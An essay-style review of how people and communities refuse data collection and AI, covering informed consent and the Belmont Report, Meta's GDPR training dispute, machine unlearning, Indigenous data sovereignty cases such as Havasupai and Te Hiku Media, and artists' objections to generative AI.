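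The facets have no numerical scale. Zong describes the campaign to ban facial recognition as collective, proactive, powerful and costly. He describes one person's withdrawal from IBM's dataset as individual, reactive, low-cost and almost powerless. He asks whether any refusal could be collective, proactive, powerful and low-cost at once, but does not answer the question.

DeVrio and colleagues looked more closely at power in 96 documented cases of people responding to harm from algorithms. They found 169 responses and sorted them into nine types, which serve three strategies, often more than one at a time. People protect themselves or others within the system, put pressure on those who control it, or strengthen their own side for later, for instance by investigating the system or organising. Uber and Lyft drivers used the first two strategies when they turned off their apps at the same moment,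 which made the pricing software register a shortage and raise fares. DeVrio and colleagues did not rate how well each type of response works.

### A covered camera and an unused chatbot

Amazon put AI cameras made by Netradyne in its delivery vans. The cameras frequently penalised drivers for unsafe driving when they had driven safely or someone else was at fault. According to DeVrio and colleagues, some drivers adapted by braking twice at stop signs, once for the camera and once where they could see the junction. Others covered the camera with stickers. Only covering the camera was a refusal, and it can be compared with one person's decision not to use a chatbot.

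| Facet | Drivers covering cameras | One person not using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Individual, unless drivers agree to act together | Individual |
| Time | Reactive, because the cameras were already penalising drivers | Reactive to the model's training, proactive about the person's own future data |
| Power | Limited, but it stops all recording by that camera | Low |
| Cost | Potentially high, since a driver risks discipline or dismissal | Low for most people, higher if an employer expects them to use it |

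The chatbot refuser scores low on power because the company doesn't depend on any one user. Refusing to use the model doesn't remove what it has already learned from its training data. The company loses at most one subscription, and if the person would have used a free version, it may even save money on computing. It also can't distinguish someone who objects from someone who hasn't yet tried the product, so it receives no demand that it could meet. Amazon, by contrast, can see which van has stopped sending pictures and has to respond, though it may do so by disciplining the driver.

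Not using a chatbot still protects the person a little by keeping their conversations from the company. They may also have reasons unrelated to changing the company, such as wanting to do their own writing. The score would rise if many paying users cancelled together and published their terms. DeVrio and colleagues likewise argue that withholding data puts more pressure on a company when people do it collectively.

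### When affected people disagree

None of the 32 articles contains a rule for cases where the affected people want different things. Tonia Sutherland, another of the drafters, writes about records that slaveholders made of the people they enslaved. She argues that digitising these records in bulk gives the dead an afterlife they cannot control, and cites the third article's commitment to laying data to rest. Suppose one descendant wants plantation inventories online so that families can trace their ancestors, and another believes that publishing the lists treats the enslaved as property again. Under the third article, they should ask what serves the people in the records, but that is what they disagree about. Under the twelfth, both count as having the best understanding. Under the thirteenth, a privileged archivist should not decide for them, but someone still has to decide whether the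 files go online.

Cowan and Rault's practice suggests one possible rule, to publish nothing without everyone's consent. That always favours whoever objects, which may suit a collection of photographs but would let a single resident stop a health survey that the rest of the town wanted.

Sutherland and colleagues reply that "Feminism is plural", and that feminisms differ in their visions, methods and aims but are united by refusing to reproduce inherited patterns of injustice. On this view, a manifesto doesn't need to rank groups or settle their disputes, because allies can refuse the same things while working towards different goals.

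This convincingly explains how coalitions form. A sex workers' group and a migrants' group could oppose the same police database and want quite different things in its place. But the reply works only where everyone affected shares the "no", and the two descendants don't. It also fits awkwardly with generative refusal, because the commitments are where feminisms differ, and describing an alternative more exactly would be likely to lose allies.

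A cooperative such as Salus can handle disagreement more easily because it knows who its members are and they can settle the terms among themselves. This is harder for groups with no membership list, such as the descendants of enslaved people or everyone whose writing was used to train a chatbot.

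## Informed refusal and consent to AI training data

A developer that cannot consult a group might still ask its members individually. Medical research has the most developed rules for asking individuals for consent, many of them prompted by past abuses. *The Belmont Report*, a statement of principles from the US health department (HHS), describes the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men so they could keep observing untreated syphilis.

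The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must explain the procedure, its purposes, risks and alternatives, and tell people that they may withdraw at any time. They must check that people understand this information. Agreement counts only if it is free of coercion, meaning a deliberate threat of harm, and of undue influence, such as an excessive reward. Davidson College's *Protecting Human Research Participants* says that nobody may be penalized or lose benefits for declining or dropping out.

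### Benjamin's three refusals

Benjamin (2016), in *Informed Refusal*, objected that the phrase "informed consent" ties informing people to getting their permission. She wanted institutions to expect that well-informed people may decline, and to consider their concerns long before recruiting anyone. She based her argument on three cases.

In 2005 Benjamin observed an American clinic for sickle cell disease, where staff worried about patients' "compliance" and "trust". Sethe Hart was raising her 15-year-old granddaughter, Destiny, who had been a patient there all her life. When a specialist recommended an inhaler, Hart asked many questions and then decided that she and Destiny would take daily walks instead. She predicted that the clinic would credit the inhaler with any improvement. She also turned down every study the clinic offered, partly because she had seen other children in poor condition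 and blamed the procedures they had undergone. Benjamin shows that Hart had thought about her reasons, but not that she was right about the inhaler. Hart was also refusing on a child's behalf, which raises questions that an adult's own refusal does not.

The second case began with a 2010 paper in *Nature* on the genomes of Archbishop Desmond Tutu and four Khoisan people from southern Africa. All five had consented in writing or on video, and ethics committees had approved the work. San leaders still objected that the researchers had bypassed their elected councils. At a 2013 workshop, council members asked whether other scientists would have to seek consent again to reuse such data. The geneticists doubted this was possible because they could not control information once it was public.

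Benjamin's third case concerns the British border agency, which in 2009 began testing asylum seekers' DNA, hair and nails to find out where they came from. It mainly targeted East Africans whom officials suspected of falsely claiming to be Somali. Geneticists pointed out that genes do not follow national borders. The agency described the samples as voluntary, but its instructions let officials count a refusal against an applicant's credibility. Benjamin concluded that a choice is coercive when one option automatically brings a penalty.

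"Automatically" slightly overstates this case. Under the instructions, an official "could" draw the inference, but needed other compelling evidence and could not make the refusal a primary reason for rejecting a claim. Still, an applicant who feared deportation would have had little reason to rely on those limits. Benjamin heard refusals only from advocates and scientists speaking for the applicants, not from the applicants themselves. She took this as a reason to build the right to refuse into institutions instead of relying on vulnerable people's courage.

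In *Evaluating Refusal*, Abramovich and Ma apply her point to generative AI and call such decisions "coerced choices". The term fits an employee who would lose a promotion for avoiding a chatbot, but less so someone who can keep their posts out of a training set without losing anything else. In that case, the problem is more likely that the person never knew they had a choice.

### Consent at the scale of the web

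To train a general-purpose model, developers copy text and images from an enormous number of websites, usually without contacting the people who wrote the material or appear in it. There is therefore no consent to examine, but there is still the question of whether developers could obtain it if they tried.

The first difficulty is telling people what they would be consenting to. A model that learns from old forum posts may later write advertisements, screen job applicants or answer medical questions, and its developer cannot list these uses beforehand. When Meta announced that it would train on Europeans' public posts, the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explained that the company would use the posts both in its own products and outside its networks, for example to train its Llama language model. A company can honestly say that the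 uses are open-ended, but then people are agreeing to uses that nobody has described.

The Belmont Report allows incomplete disclosure in research if researchers show that it is truly necessary, that any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and that they have a plan to inform participants afterwards where appropriate. An AI developer might meet the first condition but would struggle with the second, because it cannot judge the risks of uses it has not foreseen.

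People also have to understand what they are told, and online agreements are poor evidence that they do. Crooks, D’Ignazio and colleagues, in *People’s Practices in the Face of Data Power*, describe two experiments in which people signed up for an invented social network called NameDrop. Among 543 undergraduates, 93% accepted terms that gave the company their first-born child. Among 500 people aged 50 or over, 83% agreed to hand over a kidney or another organ. The experiments show that a company can infer almost nothing from a click about what the user understood, but not that people would ignore a short, separate question about AI training.

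Consent to AI training, however carefully considered, covers only the person who gives it. Someone who uploads a group photograph cannot consent for the others in it, and someone who agrees to training on her public posts may have written about her brother's depression. He has not agreed and may not know the post exists. Asking him too would be fair, but the developer would first have to identify him, which could mean collecting more personal information than it already had.

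A developer could object that this holds it to a stricter standard than a university. Davidson College's guide lists secondary use of data (reusing material collected for another purpose) among its research exemptions. The comparison is partly fair, since nobody expects a historian to get permission from everyone named in a newspaper. But a historian's study normally ends in a publication, whereas a model keeps generating answers to new questions, including some about people in its data, for as long as anyone runs it.

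### Taking data back out of a model

Withdrawal is simple before training starts, because the developer can delete the person's records. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, so that the model predicts its data better. Each document slightly changes many parameters that many other documents also change. After training, the model can still repeat some passages word for word, but its developer cannot look up one person's contribution and erase it.

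Machine unlearning refers to methods that try to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. The surest way is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but doing this for every withdrawal from a frontier model would be far too expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters until the model stops producing the material or behaves much as a retrained model would.

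Tests of unlearning are better at finding failure than at proving success. Suppose Ana asks a company to remove her posts. If the model still recites her address, the removal has failed. If it doesn't, testers know only that their prompts didn't produce the address, and a different prompt or further training might. The model may also have learned the address from a neighbour's post, which Ana's request didn't cover. Unlearning can therefore make disclosure less likely, but passing a test doesn't prove that the model is as it would have been without her data.

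This is a weaker objection to training than it may seem. The Belmont Report gives people a right to leave a study, but does not require researchers to discard what they have already learned from those who leave. By that standard, a developer could honour a withdrawal by leaving the person's data out of every later training run. But it would have to tell people before they agreed that withdrawal would affect only later runs.

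### Objecting to Meta

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of several. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", which applies when an organisation needs the data for a lawful aim that people's own rights do not outweigh. People then have a right to object under Article 21. If they say nothing, the company can use their data, which it could not do if it relied on consent.

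Meta first planned to train AI on Europeans' public posts in June 2024. The privacy group noyb urged data protection authorities in 11 countries to stop it, and complained that people would have no effective right to have their data forgotten. CR-online (2025), a German law blog, noted that users could object only to future use, and mocked the company for an objection form that people needed step-by-step tutorials to find. Meta postponed the plan after hearing from regulators. In April 2025 it announced a new start date of 27 May, and a consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the association considered the case urgent because data is hard to retrieve once it is in an AI model.

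The court refused the injunction on 23 May, for reasons set out in Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025). The judges accepted that Meta needed broad European data to build a product suited to European languages and cultures. They found that an average user could object easily, that six weeks' notice was long enough, and that users could change who saw their posts. The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive information, such as health or religion, but the judges held that users give up that protection for facts they publish about themselves.

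The court's reasoning is less persuasive on facts that users publish about other people. It held that the extra protection did not apply because training is meant to find general patterns, not to target individuals. It also held that anyone affected has to ask for removal, but the brother in the earlier example cannot do that for a post he has never seen. The court counted in Meta's favour that the company removes details such as phone and credit card numbers, but a story about an illness can identify somebody without them.

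Freshfields, a commercial law firm, finds the ruling convincing and expects it to influence courts elsewhere. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Germany's federal data protection commissioner called it "unbelievable". The judges decided the case in expedited proceedings after what Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* calls a preliminary review, so the ruling is weaker authority than a judgment after a full trial.

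Freshfields gives no figure for how many users objected. Even a known rate would be weak evidence about consent, because someone who did not fill in the form may have been happy to contribute, may have meant to object later, or may never have read the notice.

A later Irish decision may make individual objections more powerful. In 2018 a Facebook user complained that Meta had not given him all the data it held about him. Ireland's data protection regulator proposed a fine of €360 million to €430 million and an order changing how Meta handles such requests from everyone. Meta argued that one person's complaint could not lead to measures on that scale, but the High Court in Dublin rejected the argument in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026). The case concerned data access, not AI training, but the same reasoning could let a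 regulator answer one objection to training with an order that protects all users. Such an order would be slow to arrive, since the regulator's decision in this case was still a draft nearly eight years after the complaint.

### Refusing together

The case for collective refusal starts with how much work it takes to refuse alone. Crooks and colleagues report a 2020 study in which 47 people kept diaries while trying to find out what social media platforms knew about them. The participants ran into hidden settings, incomplete answers and unfamiliar file formats. After months of writing to a platform, one woman asked what she could have done: "Refused?"

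Institutions sometimes also hide the system that people might refuse. Amsterdam used a model to help put 125 children and young adults on a crime prevention list. The model picked out people who had been in contact with the police but had not been arrested or charged. The city advised its staff not to mention the algorithm when parents asked why their children were on the list. Some mothers feared reprisals if they spoke publicly. A filmmaker, a human rights lawyer and a researcher investigated the scheme together, which a single family could hardly have done. Crooks and colleagues conclude that individual refusals are necessary but need collective action to support them.

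A group has more leverage over a company than one person does, and it can also deal with the brother's problem because it can bargain over information that concerns several people at once.

But a group that can refuse for its members can also stop them from taking part. If the Cologne court had granted the injunction, Meta could not have used the posts of people who were glad to contribute. A speaker of a small language might want AI models to learn it well, even if a consumer association objects. The conflict is sharper in the San case, because the people who gave their DNA had agreed to do so. A San leader wrote that the project was far too complex to explain to rural elders with little education. That difficulty better justifies giving elders independent advice than taking the decision away from them.

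How far a group's veto should reach depends partly on how much one member's data exposes the others. A genome reveals a good deal about relatives, and the *Nature* paper drew conclusions about a whole people, whose claim to consent as a people goes beyond its members' privacy. For material that exposes nobody else, such as a recipe posted on Facebook, a group could negotiate the terms and inspect what the company does, while each member decides whether to join. This protects willing members, but the group loses some bargaining power.

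### What valid consent would leave to train on

Suppose a platform asks 100 users whether it may train AI on their posts. Five object, ten agree and 85 ignore the message. The platform may train on 95 people's posts if the law gives users only a right to object, but on just ten people's if it requires consent. The difference is the 85 people who didn't respond, and the Belmont Report cannot be read as treating silence as informed agreement.

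A consent rule would therefore make the dataset smaller and less representative. The ten who agree may be younger or keener on technology than the rest, and a model trained on their posts might serve the others badly. The Cologne court's concern for broad European data is a fair objection. Developers could partly meet it by recruiting people from groups that rarely volunteer and by paying them, as long as the payment is not large enough to be undue influence.

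Licensed data would fill some of the gap. A publisher can license its archive, but the licence, like a copyright opt-out, leaves the decision to whoever owns the text and does not get the agreement of the people the articles describe. A cooperative such as Salus comes closer to getting that agreement, because the people in its data also grant the licence.

The strictest consent rule would require a developer to name every use in advance and to remove all trace of anyone who withdraws. No general-purpose model that learns from personal data could satisfy it, so the rule would in effect halt such models. Systems with a narrow purpose could comply more easily. A hospital that wants to train software on patients' scans to detect one kind of tumour can tell the patients what the software is for and how it might fail, and can retrain it when some of them withdraw. Consent is therefore a better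 argument for narrowing AI than for stopping it.

The strictest rule also requires more than medical research does. A milder rule would let people agree to open-ended use by a named developer, after a plain warning that nobody can list the uses. The developer would have to leave anyone who withdrew out of every later training run. Under that rule, developers could still build general-purpose models from willing contributors' data, licensed collections and material that contains no personal data, but they would have to stop copying personal material from the web without asking.

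## Indigenous authority over community data

Researchers bypassed the San's elected councils for the 2010 genome paper, so better consent forms would not have satisfied the San leaders who objected to it. Such objections rest on a claim scholars call Indigenous data sovereignty, that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge. Supporters argue that a nation's right to govern itself includes deciding who may study its land and members, and that it can refuse without proving that a particular use would hurt anyone.

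Privacy is a narrower ground for refusal than a people's authority over its data. Privacy protects a person from exposure, so the claim weakens when a researcher removes the names, and it may lapse when the person agrees or dies. A people's authority continues in all these cases, and it can also cover material that was never private, such as a radio broadcast in an Indigenous language. But privacy is often the stronger claim in court, because many countries have privacy laws and regulators, while few let an Indigenous nation control data that someone else holds. *Conducting Research with Tribal Communities* notes that outsiders often fail to treat tribal communities as extensions of sovereign governments, even where the state formally recognises their sovereignty.

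### Knowing something and declining to publish it

The anthropologist Audra Simpson belongs to the community she studied, the Mohawks of Kahnawake in southern Quebec. For generations, Canada's Indian Act had stripped an Indian woman of her legal status if she married a white man, and given Indian status to a white woman who married an Indian man. People in Kahnawake were arguing bitterly over whom to count as a member. In *On Ethnographic Refusal*, Simpson (2007) describes interviewing a man who had lived there all his life but could not run for the council because he wasn't on the membership list. When she pressed him about the law, he kept answering that nobody seemed to know. Simpson already knew his situation, and she knew he was aware of that. She took his answer as a sign to stop and left the details out of her article.

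In ethnographic refusal, therefore, the interviewee declines to say more and the researcher declines to publish what she already knows. Simpson stopped where further detail would harm the community or do nothing for its sovereignty. She thought the silences were informative because they showed people rejecting the state's categories. However, readers can't check her judgement about what to leave out. The man also told her he would like to know more about the law that excluded him, so the silence did not obviously serve him.

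In *R-Words*, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang developed Simpson's example into a general argument about social science. They argue that universities invite oppressed people to speak mainly about their pain, that universities don't deserve some kinds of knowledge, and that research may not be what a situation needs. Research is a poor choice, for instance, when it is meant to persuade people who are completely closed to hearing it, as were the Cape Town officials who dismissed the sanitation audits.

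Tuck and Yang also object to the consent form because it treats what a family shares, such as its stories or the DNA in a blood sample, as one person's property to sign away. They still want people to pass stories on, but appropriately. They warn readers against carrying Indigenous ideas of sovereignty into other contexts, where "sovereignty" becomes a metaphor and people forget that real nations are still struggling for recognition.

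### What the written instruments can enforce

Indigenous organisations have put the claim into several sets of principles, and the United Nations has recognised part of it.

| Instrument | What it calls for | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| OCAP, which First Nations in Canada began to develop in 1998 for their health survey | Ownership, control, access and possession of First Nations data | Nothing alone, but a nation can put it into research contracts and withhold data it holds |
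| CARE, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, 2019 | Collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics | Nothing alone, but funders, archives and journals can make it a condition |
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, 2007 | Free, prior and informed consent to state measures that affect Indigenous peoples, and their control of their cultural heritage | Not binding as a treaty, though states can write it into national law |
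| Māori data sovereignty principles, from the network Te Mana Raraunga, 2018 | Māori authority over Māori data, with duties of guardianship and collective benefit | Nothing alone, but Māori can also appeal to the Treaty of Waitangi |

Possession is the most practical item in the table because a nation that keeps its health records on its own server can refuse a request for them without going to court.

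Free, prior and informed consent means agreement that a people gives without coercion, before the decision, and with the relevant facts. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states must consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent. Some governments read this as a duty to seek agreement in good faith, while many Indigenous organisations read it as a right to veto. On either reading, the duty falls mainly on states. An AI company that copies a website has no duty under the Declaration to the people concerned unless national law creates one.

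The Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, gives Māori a firmer basis. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, recounts that in 1986 the tribunal that hears Treaty claims accepted that te reo Māori, the Māori language, is a *taonga*, or treasure. The tribunal's recommendations are generally not binding, and the Crown carried out the ones from this claim to varying degrees. Money from a later claim to radio frequencies paid for research on Māori speech recognition. The Treaty has so far done more to help Māori build their own technology than to stop others from building it.

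### The Havasupai blood samples

Diabetes affects about half the adults of the Havasupai, a tribe that lives in the Grand Canyon. In 1989 Mabel Hanna, a member of the tribe, asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help. He brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) relies on a lawyer's long investigation of what happened next. Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia, but Martin told her the tribe would not be interested. He repeatedly told the tribal council that the project concerned only diabetes. But the form that members signed from 1990 described a study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". A person who collected samples later found people reluctant to sign and took only oral consent.

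Accounts of the collection's size differ, perhaps because some confuse samples with donors. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* gives a figure of about 400 members, while *Informed consent process at center of another suit* cites the tribe's lawsuit for a figure of nearly 400 samples from more than 180 people.

The researchers did not find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for. University researchers and colleagues elsewhere later used the blood samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration. Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai woman who had given blood, found out in 2003 at a student's dissertation presentation.

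The migration research shows most clearly how reused data can harm a group. One student's thesis used the samples to argue that the tribe's ancestors had crossed the Bering Strait from Asia. The Havasupai teach that they began in the Grand Canyon, and The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* reports that this origin is the basis of their sovereignty and their claim to be the canyon's guardians. The thesis therefore affected members who had never given blood. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented this harm. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that a study can stigmatise a group as long as the samples carry the group's name, yet American rules on human research do not cover samples separated from personal details.

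Whether the schizophrenia study had valid consent depends on who had the authority to agree to it. According to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, the tribal council had authorised research only on diabetes. A defender of the study could say that the signed form covered it, since schizophrenia is a behavioural or medical disorder. But if the decision belonged to the council, the form's vaguer wording could not extend the council's permission beyond diabetes.

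The tribe and some of its members sued in 2004. A federal judge dismissed the individuals' claims about informed consent, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009). A state court then ruled against all the plaintiffs because they had not followed Arizona's rules for notifying public bodies of a claim. Appeal judges overturned that ruling in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) and revived the case. In April 2010 the university's regents agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to work with the tribe on health, education and economic development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case* adds that the university was to return the blood and the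 study data. Markow has denied any wrongdoing.

The case set no legal precedent, because it was settled before any court decided whether a tribe can claim damages for this kind of harm, but scholars treat it as one. It showed universities that reusing a people's samples can be expensive. It also raised a hard question, because a tribal veto might seem to suppress a fact if the ancestors of the Havasupai did come from Asia. The best reply is that the tribe was controlling the use of its members' blood, which they had given for another purpose. Archaeologists remained free to study migration with other evidence.

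### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs collectively to five *iwi*, or tribes, according to a 2024 media release on the site of RNZ, the country's public radio service. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that by 2017 the broadcaster had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so its staff wanted software to do it.

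Speech recognition learns from recordings paired with the exact words spoken. Te Hiku asked people, including elders, to read phrases aloud. Mahelona and Jones (2020) report in *Indigenous ASR* that this produced more than 300 hours of such recordings in ten days, enough to train the first speech recogniser for te reo Māori with DeepSpeech, an open-source program. People contributed so quickly partly because they trusted an organisation that their own tribes owned.

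Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that a later version of the model transcribes te reo with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes te reo and English with 82%. The figures are Te Hiku's own, and Lee was writing for Nvidia, whose toolkit Te Hiku used. A community can evidently use a large company's tools without giving the company its recordings.

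Te Hiku Media shares its work under the *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian looks after data for the people it comes from but does not own it outright. Under the version of the licence for Te Hiku's transcription service, whoever submits a recording remains its guardian. They may share it with colleagues or let Te Hiku use it to improve the software, if *tikanga* (Māori custom) allows. Te Hiku accepts similar limits. The terms in the 2024 release barred it from rebroadcasting or reusing a set of recordings beyond what the parties had agreed.

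A licence binds those who accept it, but does little to stop a company that collects recordings from the web without asking. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023) was the response from Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* quotes the team's finding that the audio included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian. OpenAI did not say in its paper where these recordings came from, and the Papa Reo team inferred that the company had scraped them. The team asked who had given OpenAI access to the recordings, and who had given it the right to make and release a new work from them.

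The team admitted it had been excited about adapting Whisper for bilingual speech. It objected to the lack of permission, which a more accurate Whisper would not have fixed.

A user called mmitchell later posted *Māori language governance & removal* on a page for one of the Whisper models, asking OpenAI to work with Māori and retrain the models without their language. Someone replied that this model was English-only and that the multilingual one was elsewhere.

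### A voice that stays with three tribes

In September 2025 the University of Waikato announced a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, made by master's student Kingsley Eng under the supervision of computer scientist Te Taka Keegan (University of Waikato, *A voice for the future*, 2025). By May 2026 Keegan had decided not to release it publicly. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that he was discussing its guardianship with the speaker's three iwi. He told the magazine that guardianship should sit with them "rather than the university".

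Keegan's approach gives authority to the tribes with the closest connection to the voice. In 1News's *What is real?* (2025), he contrasted it with a generic "pan-Māori" voice and said that other tribes could make their own voices. This partly answers the question of who speaks for a people, since three tribes can decide about one woman's voice and Te Hiku's five can decide about their archive. But no single body is entitled to give a company permission to use te reo Māori as a whole, and one tribe's agreement could not bind the others.

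### When members disagree with their own authorities

Kahnawake shows that an Indigenous authority can wrong its own members. Women who had lost their status by marrying non-Indian men asked the elected band councils to let them return, and the councils refused. The women also lost in the Canadian courts, and Canada changed the law only after they took their case to the United Nations. Kahnawake then adopted a rule that members must have 50% Indian ancestry, which some people in the community defended and others attacked. A council that can decide who is a member can also decide whose objections to a data agreement count.

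One reply is that Canada imposed the rule that first divided these families, so outsiders are poorly placed to cite the quarrel against Mohawk self-government. That explains where the injustice began, but it doesn't help a woman whose council still excludes her. The better reply is to compare an Indigenous nation with any other. Many French citizens dislike some French law on data, but nobody concludes that France may not make such laws. The comparison is persuasive as long as dissenting members have a say and a way to appeal. It also works better for a tribal archive than for one member's own poems in te reo, which she may want to publish online for anyone to use, including AI companies.

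### Whether refusal leaves a language poorly served

Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that Indigenous experts think tools like Whisper can help preserve and revive languages, so refusing them may mean losing that help. Those who refused could once argue that the big companies' products worked poorly, but that argument is weaker now, at least for writing. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, complained in Scoop (2024) that global companies were still lagging in te reo pronunciation. However, *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could all answer questions in fluent te reo, and Keegan conceded that overseas companies have the resources to make models that work well.

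Those chatbots write the standardised te reo of schools and national television. In *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026), Keegan told Te Ao Māori News that much of the language's richness is in its dialects, which a general tool can miss. Community models can serve speakers whom the chatbots serve poorly, and Papa Reo is meant to help other small communities build their own models.

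This reply is convincing for transcription and synthetic voices, which a small team can build from a few hundred hours of good recordings, but much less so for a general-purpose chatbot. A University of Waikato report on training a Māori language model describes how little Māori text there is, and its dataset included machine translations. Money is also short. Papa Reo has a government grant for seven years from 2020, and the Waikato voice has its one donated year. A people that refuses the large companies' models and cannot pay for its own may have to wait a long time for a replacement.

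### Why a frontier model can train without one community

The te reo recordings made up about 0.2% of Whisper's training audio. If Māori organisations had been able to withhold them, OpenAI could have released much the same model, with te reo missing or less accurate. The company would have lost little, and te reo speakers would have noticed most. The same is true of a frontier language model, because its developers draw on far more text than any one people has written.

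Even a developer that honoured the veto would find it hard to carry out. Te reo appears in court records, song lyrics, school websites and posts by Māori who are happy to share them. A filter could remove pages written mostly in te reo, but it would miss phrases in English pages and what outsiders have written about Māori. Even if one company filtered carefully, another could still train on the same pages.

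A community has more power when a developer needs something it cannot copy from the web, such as unpublished recordings, new speech from elders, or fluent speakers to check the output. A company that wanted a good Waikato-Maniapoto voice would have to negotiate with people in Waikato. A project's location can also give a community power, as it did when the Saami Council opposed a geoengineering test that researchers wanted to run in northern Sweden. Frontier training does not depend on any single community in this way.

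A very large number of refusals could make a difference, but most of the text in a frontier model's training data comes from people who do not belong to an Indigenous nation and so cannot base a veto on a right to Indigenous self-government.

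## How artists and writers refuse generative AI

Most artists and writers rely on copyright, some control over where they publish and, in a few trades, a union, rather than on a right to self-government. They have used these to refuse generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound) by telling developers not to collect their work, altering images so that models trained on them learn the wrong thing, and going on strike.

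### What artists object to

For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States about generative AI. The interviews took place between March and May 2024. They recruited on Reddit and Twitter and asked for people with positive or negative views, but mostly sceptics came forward. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight had never used it. The artists' work ranged from video games to crochet, and only one made a living mainly from art.

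Many of them objected that developers had trained models on artists' work without asking. A fan artist compared this to tracing, which her community accepts over a template that its maker published for the purpose, but not over somebody's finished drawing. Others worried about jobs, even though most didn't depend on art for money. They expected managers to hire fewer illustrators, or to give an artist two days for a job that used to take a week. They also valued art as a connection between people, often made it as a gift, and felt that generated images lacked that connection.

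A remedy for one of these complaints may do nothing for another. Permission and payment would largely resolve the complaint about training, although one participant said she would still worry about a model trained with consent producing images that demean people. A union contract could protect jobs. Neither remedy would satisfy someone who thinks the value of a drawing lies in a person having drawn it. That person can only decline to use the tools and look for others who feel the same.

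Several participants refused in that way. One felt guilty for once asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept. Another stopped posting art online and now shows it only in person. In Zong and Matias's facets, this refusal has a high cost and very little power. Some artists also try to spot AI images and denounce whoever posted them. False accusations have hurt artists, and some now film themselves drawing in case they have to prove they made the work.

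Taylor and colleagues interpret these refusals as building a different art world, so they would count as generative refusal. This interpretation fits the gift-giving and the artists' own online communities better than it fits the person who left the internet and lost an audience. Some interviewees also did not reject generative AI entirely. A science fiction writer would never let a model write her stories but used one to edit her pitch letters, and others missed the strangeness of early AI images.

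Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their fifteen volunteers cannot represent queer artists, but other artists also want to keep their work away from AI. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals, and found that more than 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for AI companies. The survey recruited through artists' own networks, so its sample may also lean towards people who were already worried.

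### The case for deciding use by use

*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by design teachers and practitioners, recommends "critical reflective practice", which means continually weighing when to use generative AI and when to refuse it. It rejects both outright refusal and uncritical adoption. Its concern is "friction", the resistance a piece of work offers while someone is making it. A designer sketching a layout tries a line, sees that it doesn't work and learns something about the problem. If the designer asks a model for the layout instead, the model makes most of those small decisions.

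Saharan and colleagues support this with an experiment by McGuire and colleagues, who found that people were less creative when they revised an AI draft than when they wrote for themselves, unless they acted as co-creators. Saharan and colleagues also imagine an enthusiast replying that writing a prompt forces people to work out what they want. They accept that this is a kind of thinking, but not the same kind as working in the material. They do not test whether slower tools would preserve a designer's judgement.

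The middle position suits the science fiction writer, who was already practising it. It is a weaker answer to the artists who object to training without consent, because a designer can reflect on every prompt and still use a model trained on other people's drawings. It also assumes that the designer is free to choose, which an illustrator with a two-day deadline may not be. A standing refusal is cruder, but artists don't have to argue for it again each time a deadline is close, and other artists can see it and join in.

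### Asking crawlers to stay away

Artists who want to keep their work out of training data, and not just avoid AI tools, usually start with robots.txt, a plain text file on a website that lists crawlers by name and specifies which pages each may copy. GPTBot, for instance, collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot collects for Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that many AI developers use. The file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore.

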